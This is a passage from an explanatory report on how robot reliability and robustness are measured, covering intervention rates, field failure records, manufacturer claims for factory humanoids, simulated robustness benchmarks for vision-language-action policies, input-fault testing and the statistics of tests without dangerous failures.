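3. If an operator has to stop the robot, for example with the emergency stop, the tester records an abort.
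4. Timeouts and aborts both count as interventions. The hour divided by their number is the mean time between interventions, or MTBI.

The company used this test on a humanoid robot that takes items from two bins and drops them into an open box on a moving conveyor. It compared its own policy, Habilis-β, with two publicly available ones, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, all of which turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements. It trained two versions of each publicly available policy. One version learned from ordinary demonstrations, which stop after each success. The other learned from "play" recordings, in which a person moves the robot about with no set task, and "cyclic" recordings, in which the person repeats the task without a break.

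| Policy | Training data | Tasks per hour | MTBI | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Ordinary | 19 | 46.1 s | 19.6% |
| π0.5 | Play and cyclic | 79 | 94.6 s | 67.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Ordinary | 33 | 53.7 s | 33.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Play and cyclic | 63 | 78.2 s | 57.7% |
| Habilis-β | Play and cyclic, sped up | 124 | 137.4 s | 82.7% |

Even the best policy needed help about 26 times in the hour. Tommoro Robotics emphasises that Habilis-β had 6.5 times the throughput and three times the MTBI of π0.5 trained on ordinary data. Compared with π0.5 trained on play and cyclic data, it had 1.6 times the throughput and 1.5 times the MTBI. The change of data alone raised π0.5's throughput by 60 tasks per hour, more than half of the 105-task gap between its ordinary version and Habilis-β.

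An hour also gives an imprecise estimate. If interventions occur at a constant rate, 26 in one hour are compatible with a true MTBI of about 95 to 212 seconds. The better version of π0.5 needed about 38 interventions, which gives a range of 69 to 134 seconds. If the two policies needed help equally often, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in six. The difference in success rate is harder to attribute to chance, although attempts from the same bins are not fully independent.

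Mean time between interventions (MTBI) penalises faster robots. Tommoro Robotics also ran the test in simulation and averaged the results over three tasks. Habilis-β completed 572.6 tasks an hour with an MTBI of 39.2 seconds, against 120.5 tasks and 30.5 seconds for π0.5 with ordinary data. A version of Habilis-β without sped-up demonstrations completed only 250.5 tasks an hour, but its MTBI was 72.4 seconds. Speeding up the robot nearly halved its MTBI, even though its success rate rose slightly from 76.8% to 78.5%, because it attempted more tasks per hour and so reached its next failure sooner. The time between interventions matters most to a supervisor who has to stay near the robot, but interventions per 100 parcels would be a better measure for a customer who pays by the parcel.

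The time limit also sets a minimum for the MTBI. The limits for the three simulated tasks were 15, 15 and 30 seconds, so a robot that never moved would need a reset every 20 seconds on average. GR00T N1.5 with ordinary data succeeded in 0.5% of its attempts and had an MTBI of 20.4 seconds. An MTBI is therefore hard to interpret without the time limit and the throughput.

The testers of the real robot also shuffled the bins after five interventions in a row. They refilled a bin if it was less than 10% full and the robot had failed three times in a row. These rules make the test fairer to each policy but remove some of the difficult states that continuous work produces. An hour of testing is also too short to show wear and may not use up one battery charge.

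### Field robots in the early 2000s

Researchers had begun collecting failure records from real use two decades earlier. *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) used data gathered over two years from 13 robots of seven models by three manufacturers. The mean time between failures (MTBF) averaged eight hours, and availability was below 50%. Among field robots, the platform caused 42% of failures and the control system 29%.

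With a constant failure rate, such a robot has a 37% chance of finishing an eight-hour shift without a failure, and a 0.7% chance of finishing five in a row. An availability below 50% means that the robots were out of service for longer than they worked, so repairs, including any wait for a part or a technician, must have taken more than eight hours on average. These figures are averages across very different machines, so they describe any one robot only roughly.

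In *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, Carlson (2004) drew on 13 studies of robots for urban search and rescue and military operations in cities. She estimated a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure. A robot with an MTBF of 6 hours has a 26% chance of finishing an eight-hour shift without a failure, compared with 67% for an MTBF of 20 hours. Robots have changed too much since then for either figure to describe a current model.

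### Classifying failures

Carlson classified failures as physical or human to record details that a count alone omits. She sorted physical failures by the part of the robot that failed, and human failures into design failures and interaction failures. She also separated slips, in which a person intends the right action but does something else, from mistakes, in which the intention itself is wrong. For each failure, she also recorded whether someone could repair the robot in the field and whether the failure ended the mission.

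In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz (2026) used dive reports from Sentry, a deep-sea survey robot, to develop a different scheme. They wanted a description that the robot's planning software could use when no one could reach the robot to repair it.

| | Carlson | Thierauf and Scheutz |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Physical or human | Hardware, software, environment or human |
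| Circumstances | No separate category | Constant or intermittent; before, during or after a given state; caused by that state or only correlated with it |
| Effect | Ends the mission or does not | Ends the mission, changes the robot's behaviour, or wears the robot down without a visible change |
| Repair | Possible in the field or not | No separate category |

On one dive, Sentry carried a methane sensor whose drag disturbed its steering at speeds above 0.6 metres per second. The robot covered the planned altitudes and returned on time, but it wandered from its survey lines. Under Carlson's scheme, this would probably count as a human design failure that did not end the mission. Thierauf and Scheutz's scheme also records that the problem occurred above a certain speed. This suggests a remedy, and Sentry's operators planned to keep later surveys at or below 0.6 metres per second.

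Thierauf and Scheutz reviewed 445 dives and found at least one departure from the plan in 192 of them (43%), but only 24 (5%) ended in an abort. The records cover about 5,400 hours, so there was one dive with a departure per 28 hours and one abort per 225 hours. Depending on which counts as a failure, an operator could describe the same robot as failing about once a day or about once every nine days of operation.

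Thierauf and Scheutz used two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, to classify the written reports, and resolved 123 of 387 classifications by hand because the models' labels differed. The differences were partly about the definition of failure. When the labels differed on whether a dive had failed, GPT-4o had labelled it a failure because something went wrong, while Claude had labelled it a success because the robot still met its goals.

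### Robots that ran for weeks

The European research project STRANDS put wheeled robots into a care home in Vienna and an office in Tewkesbury, England. The robots guided visitors, checked fire doors and charged themselves. Hawes and colleagues measured how long each robot ran before it had an unrecoverable failure or needed unrequested help from an expert. They also measured the share of its permitted working time it spent on tasks, because a robot that does nothing can easily run for a long time.

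| Deployment | Total running time | Runs | Average run | Longest run | Share of permitted time spent on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home, 2014 | 20.8 days | 18 | 28 hours | 7.1 days | 39% |
| Office, 2014 | 21.0 days | 18 | 28 hours | 6.8 days | 18% |
| Care home, 2015 | 27.3 days | 5 | 131 hours | 15.3 days | 54% |
| Office, 2015 | 35.1 days | 2 | 422 hours | 28.0 days | 51% |

The robots ran for a total of 104 days and travelled 116 kilometres. The longest run, 28 days, ended when the motors stopped responding to commands. *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (2018), a survey, reports that the longest run of an earlier office robot from Willow Garage, a robotics laboratory, was 13 days. Of the seven STRANDS runs in 2015, two ended because of bugs in the project's own software, four because of other hardware or software faults, and one because a decorator switched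 off the robot.

Those 28 days include nights, weekends and charging. If the office robot was allowed to work for eight hours on each of 20 weekdays and spent 51% of that time on tasks, it worked for about 82 of the 672 hours.

The robots also had more help than the run lengths suggest. When something pressed a robot's bumper, a safety cut-off stopped it from driving, so it asked people nearby to push it clear. The robots recovered this way 177 times in 2015. These recoveries did not end a run, which ended only when an expert had to step in or the robot had an unrecoverable failure. Over roughly 1,500 running hours that year, a run ended about every 214 hours on average, while someone pushed a robot clear at least every 8.5 hours.

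The CoBot project's four office robots accumulated 1,279.5 hours and 1,006 kilometres over three years, in 3,199 separate runs of about 24 minutes each. Hawes and colleagues point out that the CoBots could not charge themselves, so even a very long run would have lasted only hours. The short average therefore does not show that the robots failed every 24 minutes, but with runs this short, the total hours provide little evidence about whether one robot can run for a week.

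### Humanoids in factories

Recent figures for humanoids come mostly from their makers. In March 2026, the electronics and car company Xiaomi tested a humanoid in its own car factory, where it took self-tapping nuts from a feeder and placed them on a fixture. Soha's *Robot hình người Xiaomi tự lắp ráp ô tô điện* relays Xiaomi's claim on the social network Weibo that the robot worked autonomously for three continuous hours, with a success rate of 90.2% when loading both sides of the station. The robot also met the production line's fastest cycle time of 76 seconds.

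TMTPost's *小米披露机器人进厂新进展* reports that by July Xiaomi was claiming a 98% pass rate, one percentage point below that of human workers. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) also reports the 98%. The robots had reached 90% on two newer tasks, sorting side panels for the centre console and folding empty containers.

Chip.pl (2026) converts the robot's 98% success rate in July into failures per shift. Assuming the cycle time is still 76 seconds, the robot performs about 379 operations in eight hours and fails nearly eight of them, or about one every 63 minutes. Its chance of completing a shift without a failure is about one in 2,100. At its March success rate, it would have failed about 37 operations per shift. A worker with a 99% success rate would fail nearly four.

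At 76 seconds per cycle, the three-hour March test would have included about 142 operations, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 84% to 94%. The improvement is probably real if Xiaomi based the July figure on at least a few hundred operations under similar conditions. But as Chip.pl notes, Xiaomi has not explained how it counted attempts, how often people intervened, how long repairs took or how often the robot needed servicing.

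Chip.pl also describes a demonstration by another Chinese maker, AgiBot, whose robots performed 64,828 operations in more than 64 hours. AgiBot claimed a success rate of 99.99%, which would mean about six failures. The tasks and the method of counting differed from Xiaomi's, and several robots shared the work, so the two percentages do not show which company's robot is more reliable.

Agility Robotics, an American company, reports hours of use instead of a success rate. Its humanoid, Digit, had logged more than 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026), an article on the company's filing with the US securities regulator. The article doesn't give the number of failures or interventions, so the MTBF can't be calculated from it. The MTBF could be about 1,000 hours if there were 65 failures, or about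 ten hours if there were 6,500.

Customers need to know more than a robot's total hours of use. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility, explains in Alliancy's *Robots humanoïdes* that Agility's contracts specify how fast Digit must move containers and how much of the time it must be available. At the car-parts maker Schaeffler, a dropped container can scatter parts and stop the line. Agility presumably measures availability and dropped containers for each customer, and those figures would show much more about reliability than the 65,000 hours do. A person with an emergency stop still accompanies Digit between work areas, so some of its hours of use may not be unattended.

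### What to count, and over which hours

Suppose a delivery robot is switched on for 100 hours and spends 40 of them making deliveries. Remote operators take over 16 times, and staff walk out to the robot four times. On one of those four visits, they have to take it away for repair. Its maker could truthfully report any of these averages:

| Events counted | Hours switched on per event | Hours working per event |
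|---|---|---|
| All human help (20) | 5 | 2 |
| Help on site only (4) | 25 | 10 |
| Repairs only (1) | 100 | 40 |

The largest figure is 50 times the smallest, although both describe the same robot in the same week. Leaving out remote help accounts for a factor of five, which matters because some companies rely on that help. The Hindustan Times describes firms that employ workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of semi-autonomous delivery vehicles.

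A percentage also doesn't show how many interventions there were. Results for early driverless vehicles were reported as the share of distance they drove themselves. *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* gives 98.2% of 6,000 miles for one of them. A person drove the other 108 miles or so, which could have been one long stretch or a thousand short ones.

For most buyers, the most useful figure is total human help per working hour, including remote help, because they pay for that help directly or through the price of the service. Repairs per working hour should be reported with it, because a repair takes a robot out of service for much longer than a push from a person does.

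Intervention counts leave out failures that nobody notices, such as the picking robot's box with a missing item. Makers can also lower the count by helping less, but Gao and colleagues warn that withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe or prevent it from finishing its task. Reports therefore need to give both the number of interventions and the amount of work completed correctly, which someone has to measure by checking the work.

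### Reliability growth

During development, engineers find the causes of failures and remove them, so the failure rate should fall. Engineers call this reliability growth. One common model assumes that the total number of failures N after t hours of use follows a power law:

N(t) = a × tᵇ,

where a and b are constants fitted to the failure record. If b = 1, failures keep arriving at the same rate. If b is less than 1, they become rarer, and if it is greater than 1, they become more frequent. The slope of the curve gives the current failure rate, b × N/t, so the current MTBF is the overall average, t/N, divided by b.

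In STRANDS, 36 runs had ended after about 1,000 hours in 2014, and 43 in total had ended after about 2,500 hours by the end of the 2015 deployments. Fitting the curve to those two points gives b = 0.19 and an MTBF of about 300 hours at the end of 2015. The overall average is only 58 hours per run, which describes neither year, because runs averaged 28 hours in 2014 and 214 hours in 2015.

The power law assumes gradual improvement, but the STRANDS team fixed the worst software problems between one year's deployments and the next, so the 2015 average of 214 hours is probably a safer estimate than 300. Lighter use does not explain the longer runs, since the office robots completed 4,631 tasks in 2015, up from 963 in 2014. The 2015 office average of 422 hours comes from only two runs. If the failure rate was constant, the true average could be anywhere from about 150 to 3,500 hours.

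Updates can also make a robot worse. If a maker pools the hours before and after such an update, the old version's good record can make the new version look more reliable than it is. In STRANDS, pooling has the opposite effect, because the early crashes make the later robots look worse than they were.

Makers can avoid both errors by reporting hours and failures separately for each version, but this leaves less evidence about each one. If ten robots each work 100 hours a week and receive an update every two weeks, each version runs for 2,000 hours. If the robots fail ten times in those hours, the version's estimated MTBF is 200 hours, with a 95% interval of about 109 to 417 hours. If the true MTBF is 2,000 hours, the maker can expect only one failure per version, which is too few to tell whether an update made the robots more or less reliable.

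Hardware changes raise the same problem. Most, if not all, of Agility's 65,000 hours come from versions of Digit before v5, the model Agility is now taking large orders for. Digit v5's payload is 40% larger, so the earlier hours are weaker evidence about its arms and joints than about any software it shares with older models.

A robot's software can also improve while its hardware wears out. Suppose a robot has ten software failures and two mechanical ones in its first 1,000 hours, then two software failures and ten mechanical ones in its next 1,000. Its MTBF is about 83 hours in both periods, but by the end of the second it needs new parts more than another software update.

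## How is robustness measured when conditions change?

To measure robustness, testers change the conditions on purpose, for example by dimming the lights or moving a camera, and see how the robot's success rate changes. Records from use show only how the robot performed in the conditions it happened to meet. Testers have to choose which changes to make, how large to make them, and how to combine the results into one score, and each choice can affect which of two robots looks more robust.

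### Averages, worst cases and ratios

The table gives success rates for three invented warehouse arms.

| | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 96% | 70% | 20% |
| Dim light | 90% | 66% | 20% |
| New packaging | 87% | 63% | 19% |
| Moved camera | 36% | 60% | 21% |
| Average of the three changes | 71% | 63% | 20% |
| Worst case | 36% | 60% | 19% |
| Average divided by normal rate | 74% | 90% | 100% |

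Arm A has the best average, arm B has the best worst case, and arm C has the best ratio, even though it fails four picks in five. A ratio makes a weak robot look better than it is because the robot's success rate is already low and can't fall much further.

One policy can keep a larger share of its normal performance than another and still complete fewer tasks. In tests reported in *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), changing the layout of objects lowered the success rate of the policy π0-fast from 85.5% to 70.3%, or 82% of its normal rate, and that of OpenVLA-OFT from 97.1% to 77.1%, or 79%. This share is also undefined if the robot fails every normal trial. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) ranks policies by percentage change and leaves some results undefined for this reason.

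A robot's worst-case score depends on how many changes are tested. Adding a change can lower the score but never raise it, so a robot tends to look worse when tested under 14 changes than under three. Chance lowers the score further. If a robot's true success rate is 60% under each of 14 changes, and it is tested 25 times under each, the lowest of the 14 observed rates will be about 43% on average.

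An average depends on how much weight each change gets. For a buyer, the right weights come from the operational profile. Suppose half of a warehouse's picks take place in normal conditions, 28% in dim light, 20% with new packaging and 2% with the camera out of place. Arm A would succeed in 91% of picks and arm B in 67%. In another warehouse, workers keep bumping the mast that holds the camera, so the camera is out of place for 60% of picks and conditions are normal for the rest. Arm B would do better there, succeeding in 64% of picks compared with 60% for arm A.

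Robustness results depend on the size of the change as well as its kind. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) gives results for a version of the GR00T policy at three levels of severity. As the camera shift grew, success fell from 63% to 46% and then 29%, so testing only the mildest shift would have missed most of the effect. With added distracting objects, success instead rose with severity, from 72% to 78.5% and then 81.5%. A change that the test's designer rates as more severe therefore may not make the task harder for the policy.

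A useful report gives the success rate under normal conditions and for each type and size of change. Buyers can then apply their own weights to these rates and use the worst case to decide which conditions to exclude from the operational design domain.

### Distance from normal behaviour

Success rates record only how a trial ended. Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2023), in *A Framework to Measure the Robustness of Programs in the Unpredictable Environment*, compare the whole course of a system's behaviour with and without a disturbance. Their method has four parts:

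1. They model the system as a program, a set of data and an environment. At each step the program reads and updates the data, and the environment then changes them in a partly random way.
2. Because of this randomness, each step has a probability distribution over possible data instead of a single value. The series of distributions is the system's evolution sequence.
3. A penalty function gives each possible state a number for how badly the program is meeting its objectives. For a drone, this could be its distance from the planned path.
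4. At each step, they measure the distance between the normal and the disturbed distribution. The overall distance between the two sequences is the largest of these values over time.

The distance in the fourth part is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average difference that can be achieved by matching one distribution to the other. When a simulation has produced equal numbers of normal and disturbed runs, a computer can sort both lists of penalties and pair them in order. Each pair of a normal penalty x and a disturbed penalty y contributes max(y − x, 0), so a pair adds to the distance only when the disturbed penalty is higher.

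Suppose a drone is 1 metre off course in each of four normal runs, and 0, 0, 2 and 2 metres off course in four runs with gusts. The average is 1 metre in both cases, so comparing averages would hide the two bad runs. The distance between the distributions is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4, or 1 metre, because each gusty run differs from a normal run by 1 metre.

Castiglioni and colleagues use the distance to define two properties. A program is adaptable if it returns to its intended behaviour within a given time, however far the disturbance first pushed it. It is reliable if it stays close to its intended behaviour throughout. Let D(t) be the distance at time t, η the tolerance and τ the time allowed for recovery. Then, in simplified form,

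adaptable: D(t) ≤ η for every t ≥ τ,
reliable: D(t) ≤ η for every t.

With a tolerance of 0.5 metres and a recovery time of three seconds, a drone is adaptable but not reliable if its distance from normal is 2 metres after one second, 1.1 metres after two, and at most 0.4 metres from the third second on. A drone that always stays within 0.3 metres of normal is both. A third drone stays close to normal at first but drifts 0.8 metres away after ten seconds, so it is neither, although it would pass a test that ended after three seconds.

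"Reliable" here describes a kind of robustness, because it limits how far behaviour may depart from normal and does not give the probability of uninterrupted service. The definitions usefully separate a robot that resists a push from one that recovers from it. But they require a probabilistic model of the environment and a suitable penalty function, which are hard to write for a robot in a cluttered kitchen. The paper uses the drone only as an illustration. Castiglioni and colleagues apply the method to a set of water tanks and to cooled engines under cyberattack.

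### Benchmarks that change the scene

Researchers who test robot arms usually train a policy under one set of conditions, then change one condition at a time in simulation and count successes.

Pumacay and colleagues built an early large benchmark of this kind from 20 tasks, such as opening a drawer or emptying a dishwasher. They trained each learned policy on 100 demonstrations per task and then varied 14 factors, including colours, textures, lighting, camera position, friction and mass. Individual changes lowered success by 30 to 50%, and all of them together by at least 75%. One policy, PerAct, succeeded in 6.4% of trials with every change at once, 28.1 percentage points below its normal rate.

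Many newer policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Developers commonly test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with a robot arm, and many score above 90%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions.

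Fei and colleagues tested ten policies under seven kinds of change, then extended LIBERO to 10,030 tasks covering the same seven kinds. The table shows success rates for four of the policies, and the last row shows the average drop in success rate across all ten, in percentage points.

| Policy | Normal | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Image noise | Layout | Light | Wording | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
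| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| The same, without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 72.3 | 68.2 | 73.2 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 67.7 |
| Average loss (ten policies) | – | 62 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 23 |

Moving the camera and changing the arm's starting pose reduced performance far more than the other changes. Both alter the relation between the policy's input and the movement it has to make, whereas a new tablecloth changes the image but not the correct movement.

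The ranking also depends on how large each change was. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but they placed the camera up to twice as far away, or moved it around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees. There is no common scale for judging whether that is a larger change than a new light colour. A fairer comparison would use changes likely at a particular site, such as a camera knocked two degrees out of line and the change in light between noon and dusk.

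Other tests give a different ranking of which changes harm performance most. In the 2024 benchmark, the policies that built a three-dimensional model of the scene performed well when the camera was moved, but much worse with distracting objects or changes of colour. Yang and colleagues report that newer policies are robust to changes in lighting, with success rates of 90 to 100%. Their figures support this for π0.5, but the older π0 never succeeded with strong shadows or overexposed images.

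A camera on the robot's wrist makes a policy less dependent on the external camera. In the table, OpenVLA-OFT does much better with a wrist camera when the external camera moves. But displacing the wrist camera can do more harm than displacing the external one. When Yang and colleagues displaced each camera in turn, π0.5 succeeded in 85% of trials with the external camera out of place and 60% with the wrist camera out of place. For π0, the rates were 50% and 10%. The wrist camera's mounting therefore needs closer attention.

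Changes can also interact. Suppose a robot always succeeds in normal conditions, 80% of the time in dim light and 70% of the time with a moved camera. If the two effects were independent, it would succeed 56% of the time with both. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT in 2,000 trials for each change and each pair of changes, and it consistently did worse on the pairs than independence would predict. Tests of single changes can therefore make a robot look more robust than it will be at a site where several things differ at once.

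Newer policies have improved on these scores. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a policy that expresses its movements relative to a local frame of reference, chosen based on its observations, instead of in fixed coordinates. It scored 69.7% with a changed camera and 66.0% with a changed starting pose, compared with 46.2% for the best policy in the original benchmark results. It scored 98.3% under changed lighting. Camera and starting pose remained its weakest categories.

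An improvement in the total score can come from gains under different conditions, depending on the underlying model. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares a new method, JAM, with a baseline on 1,506 of the benchmark's tasks, using two underlying models. With one model, when the camera was changed, JAM succeeded in 71 tasks where the baseline failed, and the baseline succeeded in nine where JAM failed. With the other model, those counts were 31 and 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the largest gain came when the starting poses were changed.

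### Robustness or memory?

Wording had a fairly small effect in the table, but a policy can appear robust to rewording without understanding the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT largely ignored them. When Fei and colleagues gave it a blank instruction, its success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks. When they changed the goal, for example by asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the arm usually went for the original object.

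Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in other tests. A policy instructed to put salad dressing in a basket made nearly the same movements when the instruction was changed to "xxx". When the bottle was removed, the policy closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood, and when a can of soup took the bottle's place, it picked up the soup. Two policies, OpenVLA and π0, failed every time when an object was moved more than 0.2 simulator units. The newer π0.5 sometimes succeeded at distances up to about 0.4 units.

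These failures suggest that the policies had largely memorised where to reach in each familiar scene. Memorisation would explain why changing the background had little effect on success, while moving an object reduced it sharply. It does not explain everything, because success also fell almost to zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera image. The policies needed the images, but did not use them to check that the right object was there.

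The wording of instructions affects a policy's success more when the scene is unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues took policies trained only on recordings from real robots and tested them in simulated scenes that were new to them. Vaguer instructions lowered the success rate of π0.5 from 28.0% to 15.3%. Even in LIBERO scenes, increasingly severe typing errors lowered success from 61% to 42.5% in the *LIBERO-MOR* results, although paraphrases left it at about 61%.

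A robustness test should include changes that ought to alter the robot's behaviour as well as changes that ought not to. A robot that behaves the same way when the wallpaper changes may be robust, but this result is much weaker evidence of robustness if the robot also behaves the same way when its instruction names a different object.

Averaging the two kinds of test hides the difference. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows the LIBERO-PRO procedure, with 200 trials for each kind of change, and averages the results for changed objects, positions, wording and tasks. Suppose a policy that has memorised its movements scores 95% on objects and wording and zero on positions and tasks. Its average is 47.5%, the same as a policy that scores 47.5% on all four. Yet only the first policy is dependable when positions and tasks stay the same.

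### Malformed and badly timed inputs

Software engineers define robustness as the degree to which a system or component functions correctly with invalid inputs or in stressful conditions. This definition also covers messages inside a robot, because the rest of the robot is part of each program's environment. For example, a nonsensical message from the mapping software is an internal fault for the robot as a whole, but it tests the robustness of the route planner.

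Engineers can test one program quickly by feeding it strange values, such as −1 or "not a number". The difficulty is to tell which of the resulting crashes could happen in use. Katz, Zizyte and colleagues, in *Robustness Inside Out Testing*, propose a method called RIOT that works outwards from the crash:

1. Test one program with a list of exceptional values until it fails, and keep the messages that led to the failure.
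2. Remove every message that is not needed for the failure, then find a rule for the values that cause it.
3. Vary the inputs to the whole robot to see which of them affect those values.
4. Search for whole-robot inputs that satisfy the rule and cause the failure.

One test of RIOT used Husky, a wheeled rover made by Clearpath Robotics. The rover's navigation program crashed during a replay of a few thousand messages, and RIOT reduced the messages to a single map update. The program crashed whenever the product of the update's two coordinates was negative or very large. The search then showed that an operator could cause the crash by sending the rover to an ordinary-looking destination in a narrow strip along the lower edge of the map.

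A list of strange values would have missed this fault because the destination was valid. Only about one random destination in 26,000 would have hit the strip, so testers would have needed about 60,000 tests for a 90% chance of finding the fault. But Katz and colleagues had slightly modified the rover's software for the demonstration. The original navigation program did not use those map updates, so nobody could have triggered the crash from outside.

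An input can also be valid but arrive at the wrong moment. While its arm is extended, a robot should reject an order to drive fast, though the same order is harmless once the arm has folded. Powell, Arlat and colleagues, in *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*, tested this kind of protection in the control software of Dala, an experimental planetary rover.

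One test started with a valid mission script in which a rover drove to several places, took photographs and communicated with an orbiter. Randomly deleting, inserting or reordering commands produced 293 usable scripts, and each one ran in simulation on three versions of the software. A separate program checked the logs against 21 safety rules. It looked for dangerous commands the software had let through and safe commands it had blocked, because software that rejects everything would never break a safety rule.

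| Version | Runs without a hang or a wrong reaction | Correct reactions when protection was needed |
|---|---|---|
| GenoM, an established version | 74.1% | 93.1% |
| BIP-A, an early version built with formal methods | 72.7% | 96.3% |
| BIP-B, a corrected version of BIP-A | 95.9% | 99.7% |

GenoM and BIP-A had similar scores for different reasons. GenoM had no protection for two of the four families of safety rules. BIP-A hung in 42 runs, and its developers had accidentally left out the protection for one family. One BIP-B run hung because the program that translated its design into code had a defect, so the rover's software did not match the formally verified design.

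The tests also revealed errors in how runs were judged. GenoM had an undocumented feature that let initialisation commands interrupt any activity, and the checking program counted this as a mistake. All 11 runs in which BIP-B seemed to let a dangerous command through were probably misjudged. The log had recorded two nearly simultaneous events in a different order from the one inside the software. Without those 11 runs, BIP-B's score would be 99.7%. Powell and colleagues warn that a dangerous reaction could also be misjudged as correct, an error that is harder to find.

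### When do simulated results hold for real robots?

Most of these results come from simulation, where testers can run thousands of trials without damaging anything. Whether the results hold for a real robot depends partly on the conclusion drawn from them. A simulator may rank policies correctly without predicting their success rates, or predict average success without showing which change in conditions will cause failures.

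Yang and colleagues tested the first possibility by comparing the success rates of four policies in their simulated benchmark with the policies' scores in RoboArena, the network of laboratories that compares policies on real robots. The policies ranked in the same order in both (rank correlation 1.00). The ordinary correlation, which also takes the sizes of the differences into account, was 0.68. With only four policies, a random order would match perfectly one time in 24. The comparison also covers overall performance, so it does not show that a change of lighting or camera has the same effect in simulation as on real robots.

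Pumacay and colleagues compared the effects of particular changes in simulation and on a real arm. They trained a separate copy of PerAct for each setting and tested both on four tasks. The real tests used 3D-printed copies of the simulated objects. Simulated results accounted for about 61% of the variation in real ones (R² = 0.614). Agreement was strong for seven factors, including table colour and lighting (R² between 0.74 and 0.94), and weaker for the colour of the handled object, table texture and camera position (R² between 0.46 and 0.52).

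When the table texture changed, the two copies' average success rates differed by less than five percentage points, but simulation only moderately predicted the results of individual tasks. A developer relying on the average could therefore have been wrong about which task would fail. The study also used a single type of policy, so it does not show whether simulation would correctly rank several policies by how well they cope with a moved camera.

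Physical contact is harder to simulate than appearance. According to a study that Abuelsamen cites, every existing method of calculating contact sacrifices accuracy, robustness or speed. Simulated fingers can sink slightly into the object they hold, which may make a poor grasp look secure. Pumacay and colleagues report ten correlations for individual factors, none of which concerns friction or mass. A simulated test with slippery packaging is therefore weaker evidence of how a real robot will perform than a simulated test with new wallpaper.

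The results also depend on where the policy was trained. Developers train and test LIBERO policies in the same simulator, so a drop in success shows that the training method produced a fragile policy in that simulator. The same method could produce a more robust policy with more varied real data. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by using policies trained on real recordings, but they then have to separate the effect of each change from the effect of moving from real data to a simulator.

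Simulated robustness results are most convincing when several policies have faced the same change in simulation and on the real robot, and each policy's performance fell by a similar amount in both. Without that check, a developer can use simulation to find weaknesses, then confirm the important ones with a few dozen real trials. A good simulated score needs more confirmation than a bad one, because the simulator may leave out whatever makes the real task difficult. Powell and colleagues also recommend ordinary tests on the real robot, since delays and inaccurate sensors are hard to simulate faithfully.

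### Changes that nobody listed

All these benchmarks cover only changes that their designers thought of, so their scores don't give the probability of success under other changes. A policy may pass every test of changes in camera, lighting and layout and still fail because of steam from a kettle.

Publishing a list of the kinds of change tested can make the problem worse, because developers then train for them. Fei and colleagues trained a policy on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations generated by the same process as their benchmark. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with changed starting poses. The policy had learned to handle those camera changes, but this is little evidence that it could handle a smeared lens. Testers can measure how well such training carries over to other kinds of change by keeping some of them secret until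 training is over.

Testing a list of changes can still reveal causes of failure that apply beyond the list. If a tester finds that an arm reaches for a remembered position, they can expect it to fail whenever the object has moved, even if the list didn't include a child pushing the table. Blank instructions and missing bottles will be rare in a warehouse, but testing with them reveals more about how the policy works than testing with another shade of wallpaper.

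Testers can also let a search procedure or other people choose the conditions. RIOT's search found a dangerous strip of the map that no one had suspected, and automated searches for rare failures in simulation extend the same idea. In RoboArena, evaluators in different laboratories choose their own tasks and rooms, so the test isn't limited to conditions that one team thought of.

Records from use give a rough estimate of how incomplete a list of failure causes is. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will have a new cause is the number of causes seen exactly once, divided by the total number of failures. If there have been 50 failures and six causes have each occurred once, the estimated chance is 12%. The estimate holds only while the robot and its operational profile stay the same.

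## Can testing show that dangerous failures are rare enough?

Developers can estimate how often a robot drops things by counting the drops. Counting doesn't work for dangerous failures, such as an arm striking a worker or a car hitting a child, because a robot fit for use should cause them so rarely that no affordable test would produce even one. Testers then have to decide what they can conclude from a test with no dangerous failures.

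### Tests without failures

Suppose a robot completes n independent trials without a dangerous failure. If its true probability of such a failure is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is close to −ln 0.05, or 3.00, and the limit is

p ≈ 3/n.

To show with 95% confidence that a robot avoids dangerous failures in at least 99.9% of trials, a tester must run 2,995 trials without one (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, rounded up). At 50 picks an hour, the picking robot could complete them in 60 hours. Raising the threshold to 99.9999% would require about three million picks without a dangerous failure, or nearly seven years of nonstop work.

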